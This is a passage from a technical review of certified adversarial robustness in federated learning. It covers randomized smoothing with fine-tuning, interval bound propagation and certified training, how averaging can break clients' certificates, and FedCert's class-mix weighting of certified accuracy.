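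The ordinary global model is easy to beat because it was not trained for a vote over noisy images. A harder baseline is a model that a client trains alone, using the same noise or deformations from the start. At the lower noise levels, the fine-tuned models did much better than these locally trained ones, and the gap grew with the number of clients. At the higher levels, the two were about equal with ten clients, but fine-tuning did better again in an additional experiment with 100 clients. A client with few images therefore seems to benefit from what the others have learned, even if they did not train for robustness at all.

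The improvement seems to come from the noise and deformations rather than from personalization itself. When all clients had used rotations during federated training, fine-tuning made almost no difference. The random split also left little to adapt to, because each client's images resembled everyone else's. Personalization might matter more with non-IID data, where fine-tuning could adapt a model to its client's mix of classes but could also make it forget what it learned about the rarer ones.

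With fine-tuning, the clients don't have to agree on one noise level, since each can choose its own level, or a different transformation, at the end. Lorica reverses the order, using adversarial training in the shared phase and clean images in the local one. Alfarra and colleagues also tried a compromise. The clients first trained together on general affine deformations, which include rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and then fine-tuned for rotation or translation. This also improved on the shared model.

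Alfarra and colleagues write that fine-tuning needs far less computation than robust training on local data. That is true of the robust phase, but a client that has taken part in all 45 rounds has already made 90 passes over its data. Adding noise takes almost no extra computation, so the client saves little overall. The saving would be real for a newcomer that receives a finished model, or if the robust phase used a method that needs much more computation, such as adversarial training.

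### Between local and global models

Fine-tuning starts from the global model and then lets each client go its own way. Alfarra and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the clients' models close to each other throughout training. Hanzely and Richtárik (2020), in *Federated Learning of a Mixture of Global and Local Models*, had proposed that every client keep its own parameters $\theta_i$ and pay a penalty for their distance from the average $\bar\theta$. In Alfarra and colleagues' version, the $n$ clients together minimise

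$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\lambda L_i(\theta_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\|\theta_i-\bar\theta\|_2^2\Big]$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on client $i$'s data. At $\lambda = 1$ the penalty disappears and each client trains alone. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the penalty dominates and forces all the models to become the same. At exactly zero the loss disappears too, so any set of identical models would be a solution, however bad. Alfarra and colleagues therefore describe ordinary federated training as alternating between the extremes, with local steps at $\lambda = 1$ and an averaging step at $\lambda = 0$. (Hanzely and Richtárik's own $\lambda$ multiplies only the penalty, so it runs the other way, from zero for local models to infinity for a global one.)

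Hanzely and Richtárik proved that the average training loss of the optimal mixed models is no higher than that of the best global model. This makes sense because the clients could all use the global model, for which the penalty is zero. But the proof assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and it covers training loss, not certified accuracy.

With a learning rate $\gamma$, a client updates its parameters by

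$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \gamma\Big(\lambda\nabla L_i(\theta_i) + 2(1-\lambda)(\theta_i-\bar\theta)\Big)$$

Each step reduces the loss a little and moves the model part of the way back to the average. At the starting learning rate of 0.1, the values of $\lambda$ in the experiment work out as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Share of the distance to the average closed per step | Effective learning rate for the loss |
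|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.10 |

Models with $\lambda = 0.1$, the closest to the average, were the most robust to both rotation and translation. Alfarra and colleagues conclude that local models become less robust as they diverge from the global model. They also report that mixed models at almost every value of $\lambda$ were more robust than the model from standard federated training.

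These two statements are hard to reconcile. If robustness only fell with distance from the global model, the global model should have been the most robust. Robustness may peak a short distance from it, near $\lambda = 0.1$ or below. Or the standard federated model may have drifted during training, which the pull towards the average prevents.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 0.1 strengthens the pull and also makes the steps on the loss ten times smaller. A comparison with FedProx would help separate these two effects, because FedProx penalises drift in a similar way but keeps the full gradient of the loss and produces one global model.

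### Average certified radius

To compare the values of $\lambda$, Alfarra and colleagues summarised each curve of certified accuracy in one number, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean certified radius over the $N$ test images, with misclassified images counted as zero, and it equals the area under the curve:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{image } j \text{ correct}] = \int_0^\infty \text{certified accuracy}(r)\,dr$$

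The finding about mixed models relies more on average certified radius (ACR) than the other two do. Sun and colleagues later argued that researchers should stop using this metric because it rewards large radii on easy images. They compare two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, using a noise level of 1 and 100,000 noisy copies. The first always predicts the same class, so it is right on half of the images. Its radius on those images is about 3.8, which gives an ACR of 1.9. The second is clearly better, since it is right on every image with 90% of the vote, but its ACR is only about 1.28.

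The ranking can change with the number of copies. The constant classifier has a higher ACR at 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), a slightly lower one at 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and a higher one again at 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

Sun and colleagues also showed that deliberately neglecting difficult images can raise ACR. They trained with noise, discarded the difficult images, sampled the easiest ones more often and searched for noise that still made the network misclassify them. On CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.5, this raised ACR from 0.562 to 0.760, the highest of the methods they compared, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of $p_A$.

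Their criticism depends on the formula for Gaussian noise, in which the radius rises steeply as $p_A$ approaches one. It therefore applies to Alfarra and colleagues' translation results but much less to their rotation results, which use uniform noise. With $p_B = 1 - p_A$, the certified angle is $a(2p_A - 1)$, which is linear in $p_A$, so raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much as raising it from 0.6 to 0.609. In the two-class example, the constant classifier would have an ACR of about $0.5a$ and the better one about $0.8a$, so ACR would rank them correctly.

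Since $\lambda = 0.1$ performed best for both rotation and translation, the metric alone is unlikely to explain its lead. For translation, the certified accuracy curves are better evidence than the ACR because they show whether a model gained area at small shifts or only at large ones.

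## Training clients on interval bounds

Smoothing covers L-infinity changes of 8/255 only at large L2 radii, where its certified accuracy is low. For these changes, clients can instead train the network so that a fast verifier can prove it robust. Researchers call this certified training, and most use interval bound propagation (IBP) as the verifier. Zizzo and colleagues considered certified training for their clients in 2021 but decided against it. Later centralized experiments show which of their reasons still hold.

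### A box passed through the network

IBP describes the possible values at each layer by a box, with a centre $c$ and a radius $r$ for every value. At the input, the centre is the image $x$ and the radius is $\varepsilon$ for every pixel. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns this box into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ replaces each weight by its absolute value. The absolute values are needed because every input may move up or down, and in the worst case all of them move in the direction that changes the output most. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so IBP only has to apply it to the two ends of each range:

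$$l = \max(0,\, c'-r'), \qquad u = \max(0,\, c'+r')$$

The next layer starts from the centre $(l+u)/2$ and the radius $(u-l)/2$. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, merge the last layer with the subtraction of one class score from another, so the final box gives a lower limit on the correct class's lead over each wrong class. IBP certifies the prediction if all these limits are above zero.

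Take a network with two inputs, $x = (1, 0)$, and two hidden values:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

Suppose the correct class leads the only wrong class by the margin $2h_1 - h_2$. At a radius of 0.1, both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ have centre 1 and radius 0.2. The hidden values therefore lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The margin has centre $2 - 1 = 1$ and radius $2 \times 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6$, so it is at least 0.4 and IBP certifies the prediction.

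The true minimum is 0.6. Since both hidden values stay positive, the margin equals $x_1 - 3x_2$, which is smallest at $(0.9, 0.1)$. IBP loses 0.2 by combining the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although the first requires $x_1 = 0.9$ and the second requires $x_1 = 1.1$. At a radius of 0.2, the IBP limit is −0.2 and certification fails, although the true minimum is still 0.2. In general, IBP guarantees a lead of $1 - 6\varepsilon$ and the true worst case is $1 - 4\varepsilon$. IBP can therefore certify radii below 0.167, while the prediction is stable up to 0.25. (A zonotope would be exact here, because it keeps track of the shared dependence on $x_1$.)

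The difference between 6 and 4 comes from paths that cancel. The input $x_1$ affects the margin along two paths, with weights 2 and −1. Their true combined effect is 1, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 3. For $x_2$ the weights are −2 and −1, which don't cancel, so the IBP value of 3 is exact. Training on IBP bounds therefore discourages cancellation. If the margin were $2h_1$ alone, IBP would be exact, but the network could no longer use $x_1 + x_2$. Such restrictions are a large part of why certified training lowers accuracy.

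### The certified loss

Let $\underline{m}_{y'}$ be the lower limit on the correct class's lead over a wrong class $y'$. The certified loss is the usual cross-entropy with these limits in place of the actual leads:

$$\overline{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{y' \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_{y'}}\Big)$$

The certified loss is never smaller than the true worst-case loss, because the loss falls as each lead grows. In the example, the loss on the unaltered input is 0.31. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.44 and the certified loss is 0.51. At a radius of 0.2, the worst-case loss is 0.60 and the certified loss is 0.80. The PGD loss is never larger than the worst-case loss.

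A network that ignores its input has perfectly tight bounds. If it gives ten classes equal scores, its certified loss is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, at every radius. An untrained network usually has a far higher certified loss at the full radius, so training may reduce the loss fastest by moving towards this useless solution. To avoid this, De Palma and colleagues start their long schedule with one pass of ordinary training, then increase the radius from zero to its target over the first half of 160 passes. Even so, their IBP networks for CIFAR-10 ended with a certified loss of 1.92 at 8/255 and 2.22 at 24/255, which is only 0.08 below the loss for equal scores.

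Newer methods mix certified and adversarial training, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare the two best-known versions. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the losses:

$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,\overline{L}$$

SABR passes a smaller box, placed near an adversarial example, through the network. In the worked example at a radius of 0.2, the worst input is $(0.8, 0.2)$. A half-sized box placed as close to that input as possible, while staying inside the allowed region, has centre $(0.9, 0.1)$ and radius 0.1. IBP gives a lower limit of 0 for this box and −0.2 for the full box, while the true minimum is 0.2.

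These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so they don't certify the network during training. The final certificates are still sound because a verifier checks the finished network over the whole region. A slow, precise verifier can also certify networks that are too complex for IBP to certify.

### A federated version

Clients could use this recipe within federated averaging. The procedure below is a construction that shows how the parts would fit together, and it does not describe a published experiment. In round $t$, the server sends the selected clients the current parameters, a radius $\varepsilon_t$ and a weight $\kappa_t$ for the ordinary loss. For every minibatch, a client does the following:

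1. It forms a box around each image, with radius $\varepsilon_t$ for every pixel.
2. It passes the centres and radii through the network to get the lower limits on the correct class's leads.
3. It computes the ordinary loss $L$ and the certified loss $\overline{L}$, and combines them as $\kappa_t L + (1-\kappa_t)\overline{L}$.
4. It takes a gradient step on the parameters, limiting the size of the gradient.

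After its local passes, the client returns its parameters and the server averages them as usual. For a target radius $\varepsilon$, the server could set

$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

while lowering $\kappa_t$ from 1 towards 0. If the radius grew over the first half of training, as in the centralized recipe, $T$ would be 75 in a run of 150 rounds. The server should control the schedule because clients don't take part equally often. If it picks 10% of them at random in each round, most will have taken part between 4 and 16 times after 100 rounds. If each client counted its own steps, clients in the same round would be training for different radii.

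A client using a mixed loss would also run PGD against its local model. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT method would also need a teacher, so the federation would first have to complete adversarial training. The student then learns to match the teacher's predictions for clean images when given altered versions of them. DBFAT's second term does almost the same, with the current global model as the teacher. A federated AD-CERT could therefore also help clients that have few examples of some classes.

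Shah and colleagues attribute part of the client drift to a feedback loop between local models and adversarial examples. Pure IBP might weaken this loop because every client uses the same kind of box, whatever its model has learned. But the bounds still depend on the local weights, and different mixes of classes still make the models diverge, so only an experiment could show how much drift remains.

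Batch normalization is likely to cause problems when clients hold different kinds of data. The standard network for certified training uses it to rescale values by the statistics of the current minibatch. Those statistics differ between a client with mostly ship images and one with mostly cat images, and they affect the bounds as well as the predictions.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Zizzo and colleagues objected mainly that certified training lowers clean accuracy more than PGD training does, and noted that it can also lower accuracy under PGD attack. Melis and colleagues provide figures for centralized training at equal L-infinity radii. All the networks in the table have the same seven-layer architecture, but most of the IBP figures come from an earlier benchmark, CTBench. The attack was AutoAttack, and the "certified" figures come from a verifier limited to 1,000 seconds per image.

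| Dataset | Radius | Adversarial training: clean / attacked | Pure IBP: clean / certified | AD-CERT: clean / attacked / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% / 98.97% | 98.87% / 98.26% | 99.25% / 98.55% / 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% / 93.83% | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.85% / 94.64% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% / 72.41% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 79.21% / 68.39% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% / 41.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 53.69% / 36.69% / 35.84% |
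| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% / 33.16% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 40.06% / 31.14% / 28.19% |

On MNIST, the objection is now weak. At a radius of 0.3, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 93.98%, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack is 93.83%. Since accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the certified network is provably more robust on these test images. The margin is only about 15 images out of 10,000, and the certified network's clean accuracy is 0.58 points lower.

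On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, combining IBP with adversarial training has reduced IBP's gap in clean accuracy by more than half. Pure IBP's clean accuracy was 21 points below that of adversarial training. AD-CERT, which combines the two, is about nine points below, and its certified accuracy is nine points higher than IBP's. The improvement is similar on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

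At 8/255, the objection still holds. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than pure IBP's, and its clean accuracy is 20 points lower than with adversarial training. The gap in clean accuracy may be larger, because another adversarially trained network in the same study had 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% accuracy under attack at this radius. Federated models also have lower clean accuracy to begin with. SFAT, for instance, had 63.36% on CIFAR-10, so a 20-point drop would leave about 43%.

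The high cost at 8/255 is awkward, because that is also where interval training has an advantage over smoothing.

### Accuracy under attack

At moderate radii, certified training still tends to reduce accuracy under attack, by five points for AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues asked whether certified training could instead improve this accuracy. They compared pure IBP with training on ten-step PGD, using the same seven-layer network and the long schedule. They computed certified accuracy with IBP alone, without a slower verifier.

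| Dataset | Radius | PGD training: clean / attacked | Pure IBP: clean / attacked / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 77.07% / 40.14% | 39.37% / 29.43% / 29.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 58.44% / 21.13% | 31.65% / 21.72% / 21.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24/255 | 39.99% / 15.14% | 23.51% / 16.73% / 16.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24/255 | 23.56% / 6.15% | 7.29% / 3.78% / 3.67% |

IBP overtakes PGD training on CIFAR-10 as the radius grows. At 24/255, its certified accuracy exceeds the PGD network's accuracy under attack by more than the variation between training runs. This contradicts a general claim that certified training weakens robustness, but the IBP network classifies only 23.51% of unaltered images correctly, which few users would accept. On CIFAR-100, IBP does worse than PGD training on every measure except certified accuracy, which was zero for PGD training under IBP bounds.

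De Palma and colleagues also used interval bounds as a small addition to adversarial training. At 8/255, a mixed loss called Exp-IBP reached 38.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, using only a single-step attack during training. This was a little better than five-step PGD training, at 37.32%, and a little worse than ten-step training. IBP certified none of the images, so clients would get a better form of adversarial training without a guarantee.

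The approach is most useful where single-step training fails. At 24/255, a network trained on a noisy version of FGSM had an accuracy of 0.23% under AutoAttack, although it classified 57.46% of clean images correctly. A penalty called ForwAbs raised the attacked accuracy to 14.39% and lowered the clean accuracy to 30.15%. ForwAbs adds up the widths that the final box would have if every ReLU let its input through:

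$$2\varepsilon\,\mathbf{1}^{\!\top}|W^n|\cdots|W^1|\,\mathbf{1}$$

For the network in the worked example, this gives $2 \times 0.1 \times 6 = 1.2$ at a radius of 0.1, which equals the width of the margin's range from 0.4 to 1.6.

For a network without batch normalization, ForwAbs depends only on the weights and the radius. A server could therefore compute it from each client's parameters, without any data, to look for clients that skipped this part of the training. A client could easily cheat this check by scaling down its weights, which reduces ForwAbs.

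### Open questions, depth and tuning

Zizzo and colleagues also thought certified training had too many open questions of its own to be ready for clients, and called its use in federated learning "an open challenge". Their example was the strange finding that more precise bounds gave worse certified results. Melis and colleagues cite two later explanations, which give a reasonable account of why a verifier as crude as IBP works best in training. Tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise, and IBP training, unlike training on other bounds, makes the network itself easier to bound.

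Network depth is still limited in practice because the boxes tend to widen from one layer to the next, so most researchers use the seven-layer network. De Palma and colleagues found that, among untrained networks at 24/255, the IBP loss was more than $10^{10}$ times larger for an 18-layer network than for the shallower ones. They could not apply pure IBP training directly to the deeper network in their usual setup. Alfarra and colleagues' clients trained a ResNet18 for smoothing without this difficulty.

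Tuning may be a bigger obstacle. Kaulen and colleagues compared certified training methods by their whole trade-off curves between clean and certified accuracy, instead of at one chosen setting for each. They used an optimiser to search over learning rates, schedules, radii and loss weights, with 300 trials for each benchmark, and then verified the best networks. The search found better settings for nearly all the methods tested. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR improved by more than 1% in both clean and certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines IBP with tighter linear bounds, gained almost 6% in clean accuracy over earlier results.

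In the main comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, all four methods contributed to the best trade-off curve at radius 8/255, and the differences were fairly small. Pure IBP was among the best when clean accuracy mattered more. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, which agrees with the first table, where AD-CERT gains only half a point over IBP.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that many published figures are too optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. They cite CTBench as one example. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, the trade-off curves were worse in every case. The older certificates remain valid for the images they cover, but accuracy on new images will probably be lower than reported.

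This kind of search would be very hard for a federation, since each trial is a complete federated training run. Zizzo and colleagues found in their 2020 experiments that searching for even one schedule wasn't always feasible. Certified training has several interacting schedules, and a bad setting can severely harm the results. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues reduced the weight $\alpha$ of the IBP loss from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. A federation that set $\alpha$ slightly too low could end up with good accuracy under attack but few certificates.

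### Lipschitz-constrained networks

Another way to guarantee stable predictions is to build the network to be 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm, meaning that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the correct class's score can fall by at most $\varepsilon$ and any other class's score can rise by at most $\varepsilon$, so the prediction cannot change if the correct class leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 8/255$, this requires a lead of more than 0.063, which a device can check from the ordinary class scores.

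A linear layer has this property if the absolute weights in each row sum to at most 1. ReLUs have it too, and so does any sequence of such layers. In the worked example, the rows of the first layer sum to 2 and the output row sums to 3, so the margin can change by at most six times the radius. The guaranteed margin is therefore $1 - 6\varepsilon$, the same as with IBP. Lipschitz-constrained networks keep these sums small throughout training, and if the constraint is a bound on the row sums, averaging the clients' weights preserves it.

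In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, a specialised 1-Lipschitz network without ReLUs, had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at 40.39%. This was within two points of the 41.99% that the adversarially trained network achieved under attack. SortNet's clean accuracy was 54.84%, about one point higher than AD-CERT's but almost 19 points lower than the adversarially trained network's. SortNet was much less competitive in other settings, with a certified accuracy of 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, eight points below AD-CERT, and only 18.18% on TinyImageNet. A federation would have to choose this architecture at the start, because it could not fine-tune an existing ReLU network into a SortNet.

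### Boxes of inputs and boxes of weights

Federated learning researchers have also used IBP to check models that clients trained in another way. In *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport*, Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues (September 2026) studied clients that communicate with the server only once. Each client trains a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for every weight instead of a single value. The clients use a standard Bayesian training loss without interval bounds, so the experiments don't measure how accurate models are when clients use certified training.

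The IBP check covers adversarial changes to the input and uncertainty about the weights at the same time. It starts with a box of allowed images and a box of possible weights. IBP bounds the product of a weight and an input by the smallest and largest of the four products of their end points. For example, if a weight lies between 0.99 and 1.01 and a pixel between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.891 and 1.111. If the check succeeds, no wrong class outscores the correct one for any image and any set of weights in the two boxes.

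However, Mohammadi and colleagues covered only extremely small changes to the input, using an L-infinity radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step out of 255. An ordinary image file stores whole steps, so an attacker who has to submit one can't make a change this small. The certified MNIST networks in the first table covered radii 100 to 300 times larger. The uncertainty in the weights was also small, since the researchers fixed every standard deviation at 0.00001 after training.

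Their percentages also differ from certified accuracy. For each setting, they picked 50 test images that the model already classified correctly, computed for each image a lower bound on the probability that a model drawn from the distribution would pass the check, and averaged the bounds. Because misclassified images are left out, a model that got half of its test images wrong could still score well. When they searched for safe weights directly in the distribution produced by federated averaging, the mean ranged from 72.58% to 91.20% across two datasets and three small networks.

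Even a network that no attack could fool would have a certified probability below 100%, because a randomly drawn set of weights counts only if every weight lies inside the box. The largest boxes extended seven standard deviations either side of a random draw. Two independent draws of one weight differ by more than that only about seven times in ten million, but the MNIST network with 128 hidden units has 101,770 weights and biases. All of them lie inside the box about 93% of the time, compared with 96% for the network with 64 units. This probably helps explain why the 128-unit network didn't have the highest certified probability of the three, although it was the most accurate.

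## From the clients' certificates to one figure for the federation

A client that trains on interval bounds or noisy images can certify its own model before sending the parameters to the server, but its certificates apply only to those parameters. After the server averages them with the other clients' parameters, the resulting model may have none of the guarantees that the clients proved for their own models.

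### How averaging can destroy a certificate

Take two clients whose networks have one input $x$, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The networks predict "positive" if the output is above zero. The first client has hidden weights (1, −1) and the same values as output weights. The second has (−1, 1) in both places. Both networks compute the same function:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x$$

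At $x = 1$, interval bounds certify "positive" for both networks at every radius below 1. But the average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input and doesn't separate positive inputs from negative ones.

The result gets worse if both networks also subtract 0.1 from their output. Each client can still certify "positive" at $x = 1$ for radii below 0.9. But the averaged network now outputs −0.1 everywhere, so it predicts "negative", and a verifier would correctly certify that wrong prediction at every radius.

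The two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units. Federated averaging makes such a swap unlikely because all clients start each round from the same parameters. But smaller differences can also cause problems. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the set of safe parameters is generally not convex, so a point halfway between two safe networks may be unsafe.

They tried to derive a guarantee for the averaged model from the clients' guarantees. For each test image, a client keeps up to eight boxes of possible weights and computes the probability that its own weights fall in each. The server takes one box from every client, averages their end points, and checks the resulting box with interval bounds. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations that pass gives a guaranteed probability that the averaged model is safe. This probability ranged from 22.51% to 46.89%, roughly 31%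 to 57% of what they could certify by searching around the averaged model directly.

The gap widened with more clients and with more uneven class mixes. The number of clients matters partly because all their weights must fall inside their boxes at once. If each client's boxes cover 90% of its distribution, this happens for five clients only 59% of the time, even if every combination passes the check.

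### Certifying the final model

Someone therefore has to certify the model after the last averaging step. Every personalized copy also needs its own certification, because fine-tuning changes the parameters again.

With randomized smoothing, a client may be able to reuse some of its earlier work. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, bound the share $\zeta$ of noisy copies on which the old and new networks disagree. If the old network gave the top class at least a share $p_A$ of the vote, the new one gives it at least $p_A - \zeta$. As long as this is above one half, the new certified radius is

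$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \zeta)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.9$, a disagreement of 1% reduces the radius from 0.32 to 0.31, one of 30% reduces it to 0.06, and one of 40% reduces it to zero. The client estimates $\zeta$ by reusing the noise from the first certification, and needs relatively few noisy copies when the networks rarely disagree.

Ugare and colleagues tested this on compressed networks, where the average disagreement was 1% or less, and made certification up to 4.1 times faster. Fine-tuning on a client's own data might change many more predictions. The formula also never gives a larger radius than before, so it can't show any gain in robustness from fine-tuning.

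### Weighting clients by their class mix

Once the clients have the final model, each can certify it on its own images, but the server may want one figure for the whole federation. In Zizzo and colleagues' scheme, the server certified the model on images it had kept back. *FedCert* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the server has no images. Each client instead reports its certified accuracy and its class mix, and the server combines the reports.

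The clients use the smoothing procedure of Cohen and colleagues. It guarantees that the majority vote over noisy copies of an input stays the same under every change within the radius, as Ugare and colleagues state. A footnote in *FedCert* defines provable robustness more weakly, as a prediction staying correct under random noise. A network may classify nearly all noisy copies correctly and still fail on one small, carefully chosen change that random noise would almost never produce.

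The obvious way to combine the reports is to weight each client by the number of its test images:

$$c(D) = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,c(D_i)$$

where $c(D_i)$ is the certified accuracy on client $i$'s $n_i$ images. Nguyen and colleagues' first lemma says that this is exact for all the clients' images taken together. The trouble is that the model may meet a different mix of classes in use.

Suppose client A holds 900 images of one class and certifies 80% of them, while client B holds 100 images of another class and certifies 40%. Weighting each client by its number of images gives 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. If the two classes are equally common when the model is used, the right figure is 60%.

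The second lemma describes when reweighting works. Let $p(S)$ be the class mix in use and $p(D_i)$ the mix of client $i$. If non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one satisfy

$$p(S) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, p(D_i)$$

then the same weights applied to the clients' certified accuracies give the expected certified accuracy in use. The proof splits each client's result by class. If images of a class look alike everywhere, that class has the same expected certified accuracy $L_j$ at every client, and only the class shares matter. In the example, the weights are one half each.

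Often no set of weights matches the target exactly. Let $\delta$ be the L2 distance between the target mix and the closest mix that the server can find. The theorem in *FedCert* then limits the error to

$$\delta\,Q, \qquad Q = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (L_j - \bar L)^2}$$

where $\bar L$ is the mean of the $L_j$. The error is therefore small if the mixes nearly match or if all classes are about equally easy to certify. For volume weighting in the example, $\delta$ is 0.57 and $Q$ is 0.28, so the limit is 0.16, which is exactly the 16 points between 76% and 60%.

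The server can compute $\delta$ but not $Q$, because it doesn't know the certified accuracy of each class. With ten classes, $Q$ can be as large as 1.58, so a mismatch of 0.05 could cause an error of almost eight points. With 100 classes, the same mismatch could cause an error of up to 25 points.

### Small clients and the search for weights

The lemmas concern expected values, and a small client's result may be far from its expected value. For example, a client with five test images can only report multiples of 20%. The search for weights uses only class mixes, so it might give such a client a large share of the total.

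FedCert therefore merges clients with fewer than 50 test images. The server sorts them by size and combines them into groups of at least 50 images, if enough remain. It computes each group's class mix and certified accuracy by volume weighting, which is exact by the first lemma. Even so, a certified accuracy of 50% measured on 50 images has a margin of error of about 14 points.

The server then draws ten clients at random, merges the small ones and solves a convex optimisation problem for the best weights. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps the draw whose class mix comes closest to the target. Without merging, ten clients can't match the target better than the full set can, since the server could weight the full set and give every client outside the ten a weight of zero. The random draws also leave most of the clients' images unused.

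More simply, each client could report how many test images it has in each class and how many of those it certified. The server could add these counts across all clients, divide to get each $L_j$, and apply the target mix directly. This would make $\delta$ zero if every class appears in at least one client's test set, and secure aggregation could hide the individual clients' counts. Nguyen and colleagues compare FedCert only with volume weighting.

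### Errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The experiments split 50,000 images among 100 clients, each of which kept a fifth of its images for testing. Another 10,000 images served as the target data, on which Nguyen and colleagues computed the true certified accuracy. They trained two networks, ResNet-18 and the smaller MobileNetV2, with Gaussian noise added to the images. (They call this adversarial training, but it involves no attack.)

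The experiments used two uneven splits. One drew the shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, and the other followed a Pareto distribution, so that a few clients held most of the images of a class. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points, over L2 radii from 0 to 1.

| Network and dataset | Split | Volume weighting | FedCert, no grouping | FedCert, grouping |
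|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet | 6.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Pareto | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Dirichlet | 5.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Pareto | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet | 10.9 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Pareto | 6.2 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | Dirichlet | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
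| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | Pareto | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

FedCert with grouping had the smallest error in all eight settings. An error of a few tenths of a percentage point can still be large in relative terms. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the Pareto split, an error of 0.7 points corresponds to a mean relative error of 18.7%, because few images are certifiable at the larger radii.

Grouping did not always help. On CIFAR-10 with milder Dirichlet skews, it raised FedCert's error from 5.3 to 6.5 points at a parameter of 1, from 3.0 to 7.9 at 2, and from 3.3 to 5.3 at 3. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the clients in these settings were similar in size, and merging some of them created an imbalance.

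The errors also depend on how the clients trained the model. On the harshest Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10, FedCert with grouping was off by 1.4 points for FedAvg, 9.6 for FedProx and 0.5 for Scaffold, which corrects the clients' drift. A server could not have predicted these differences just from how well the class mixes matched.

Matching the target class mix more closely didn't reliably improve the estimate either. More draws should give a closer match, but in one setting the error without grouping rose from 2.6 points at 1,000 draws to 8.1 at 2,000, then fell to 2.1 at 3,000. Sampling error is a likely cause, since ten clients hold only about 1,000 test images on average and most of the weight may fall on a few of them.

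The large errors of volume weighting are harder to explain. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in each class. If the 100 clients together held all of them, their combined class mix would have been about even, like the standard test set's, and volume weighting should have been accurate to within a point or two. But its error was 6.1 points on the harshest Dirichlet split and 15.2 on the mildest. By the theorem, differences in class mix can cause an error of 15.2 points only if $\delta$ is at least 0.096. Either the split left some classes underrepresented in the clients' combined data, or something other than class mix caused much of the error.

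A more direct test varied the target mix while keeping the clients' data fixed. As the distance between the two mixes grew from 0.2 to 0.6, the error of volume weighting increased sharply and FedCert's increased less. FedCert was designed for this situation, so this test is better evidence for the method than the table is.

### When the assumptions fail

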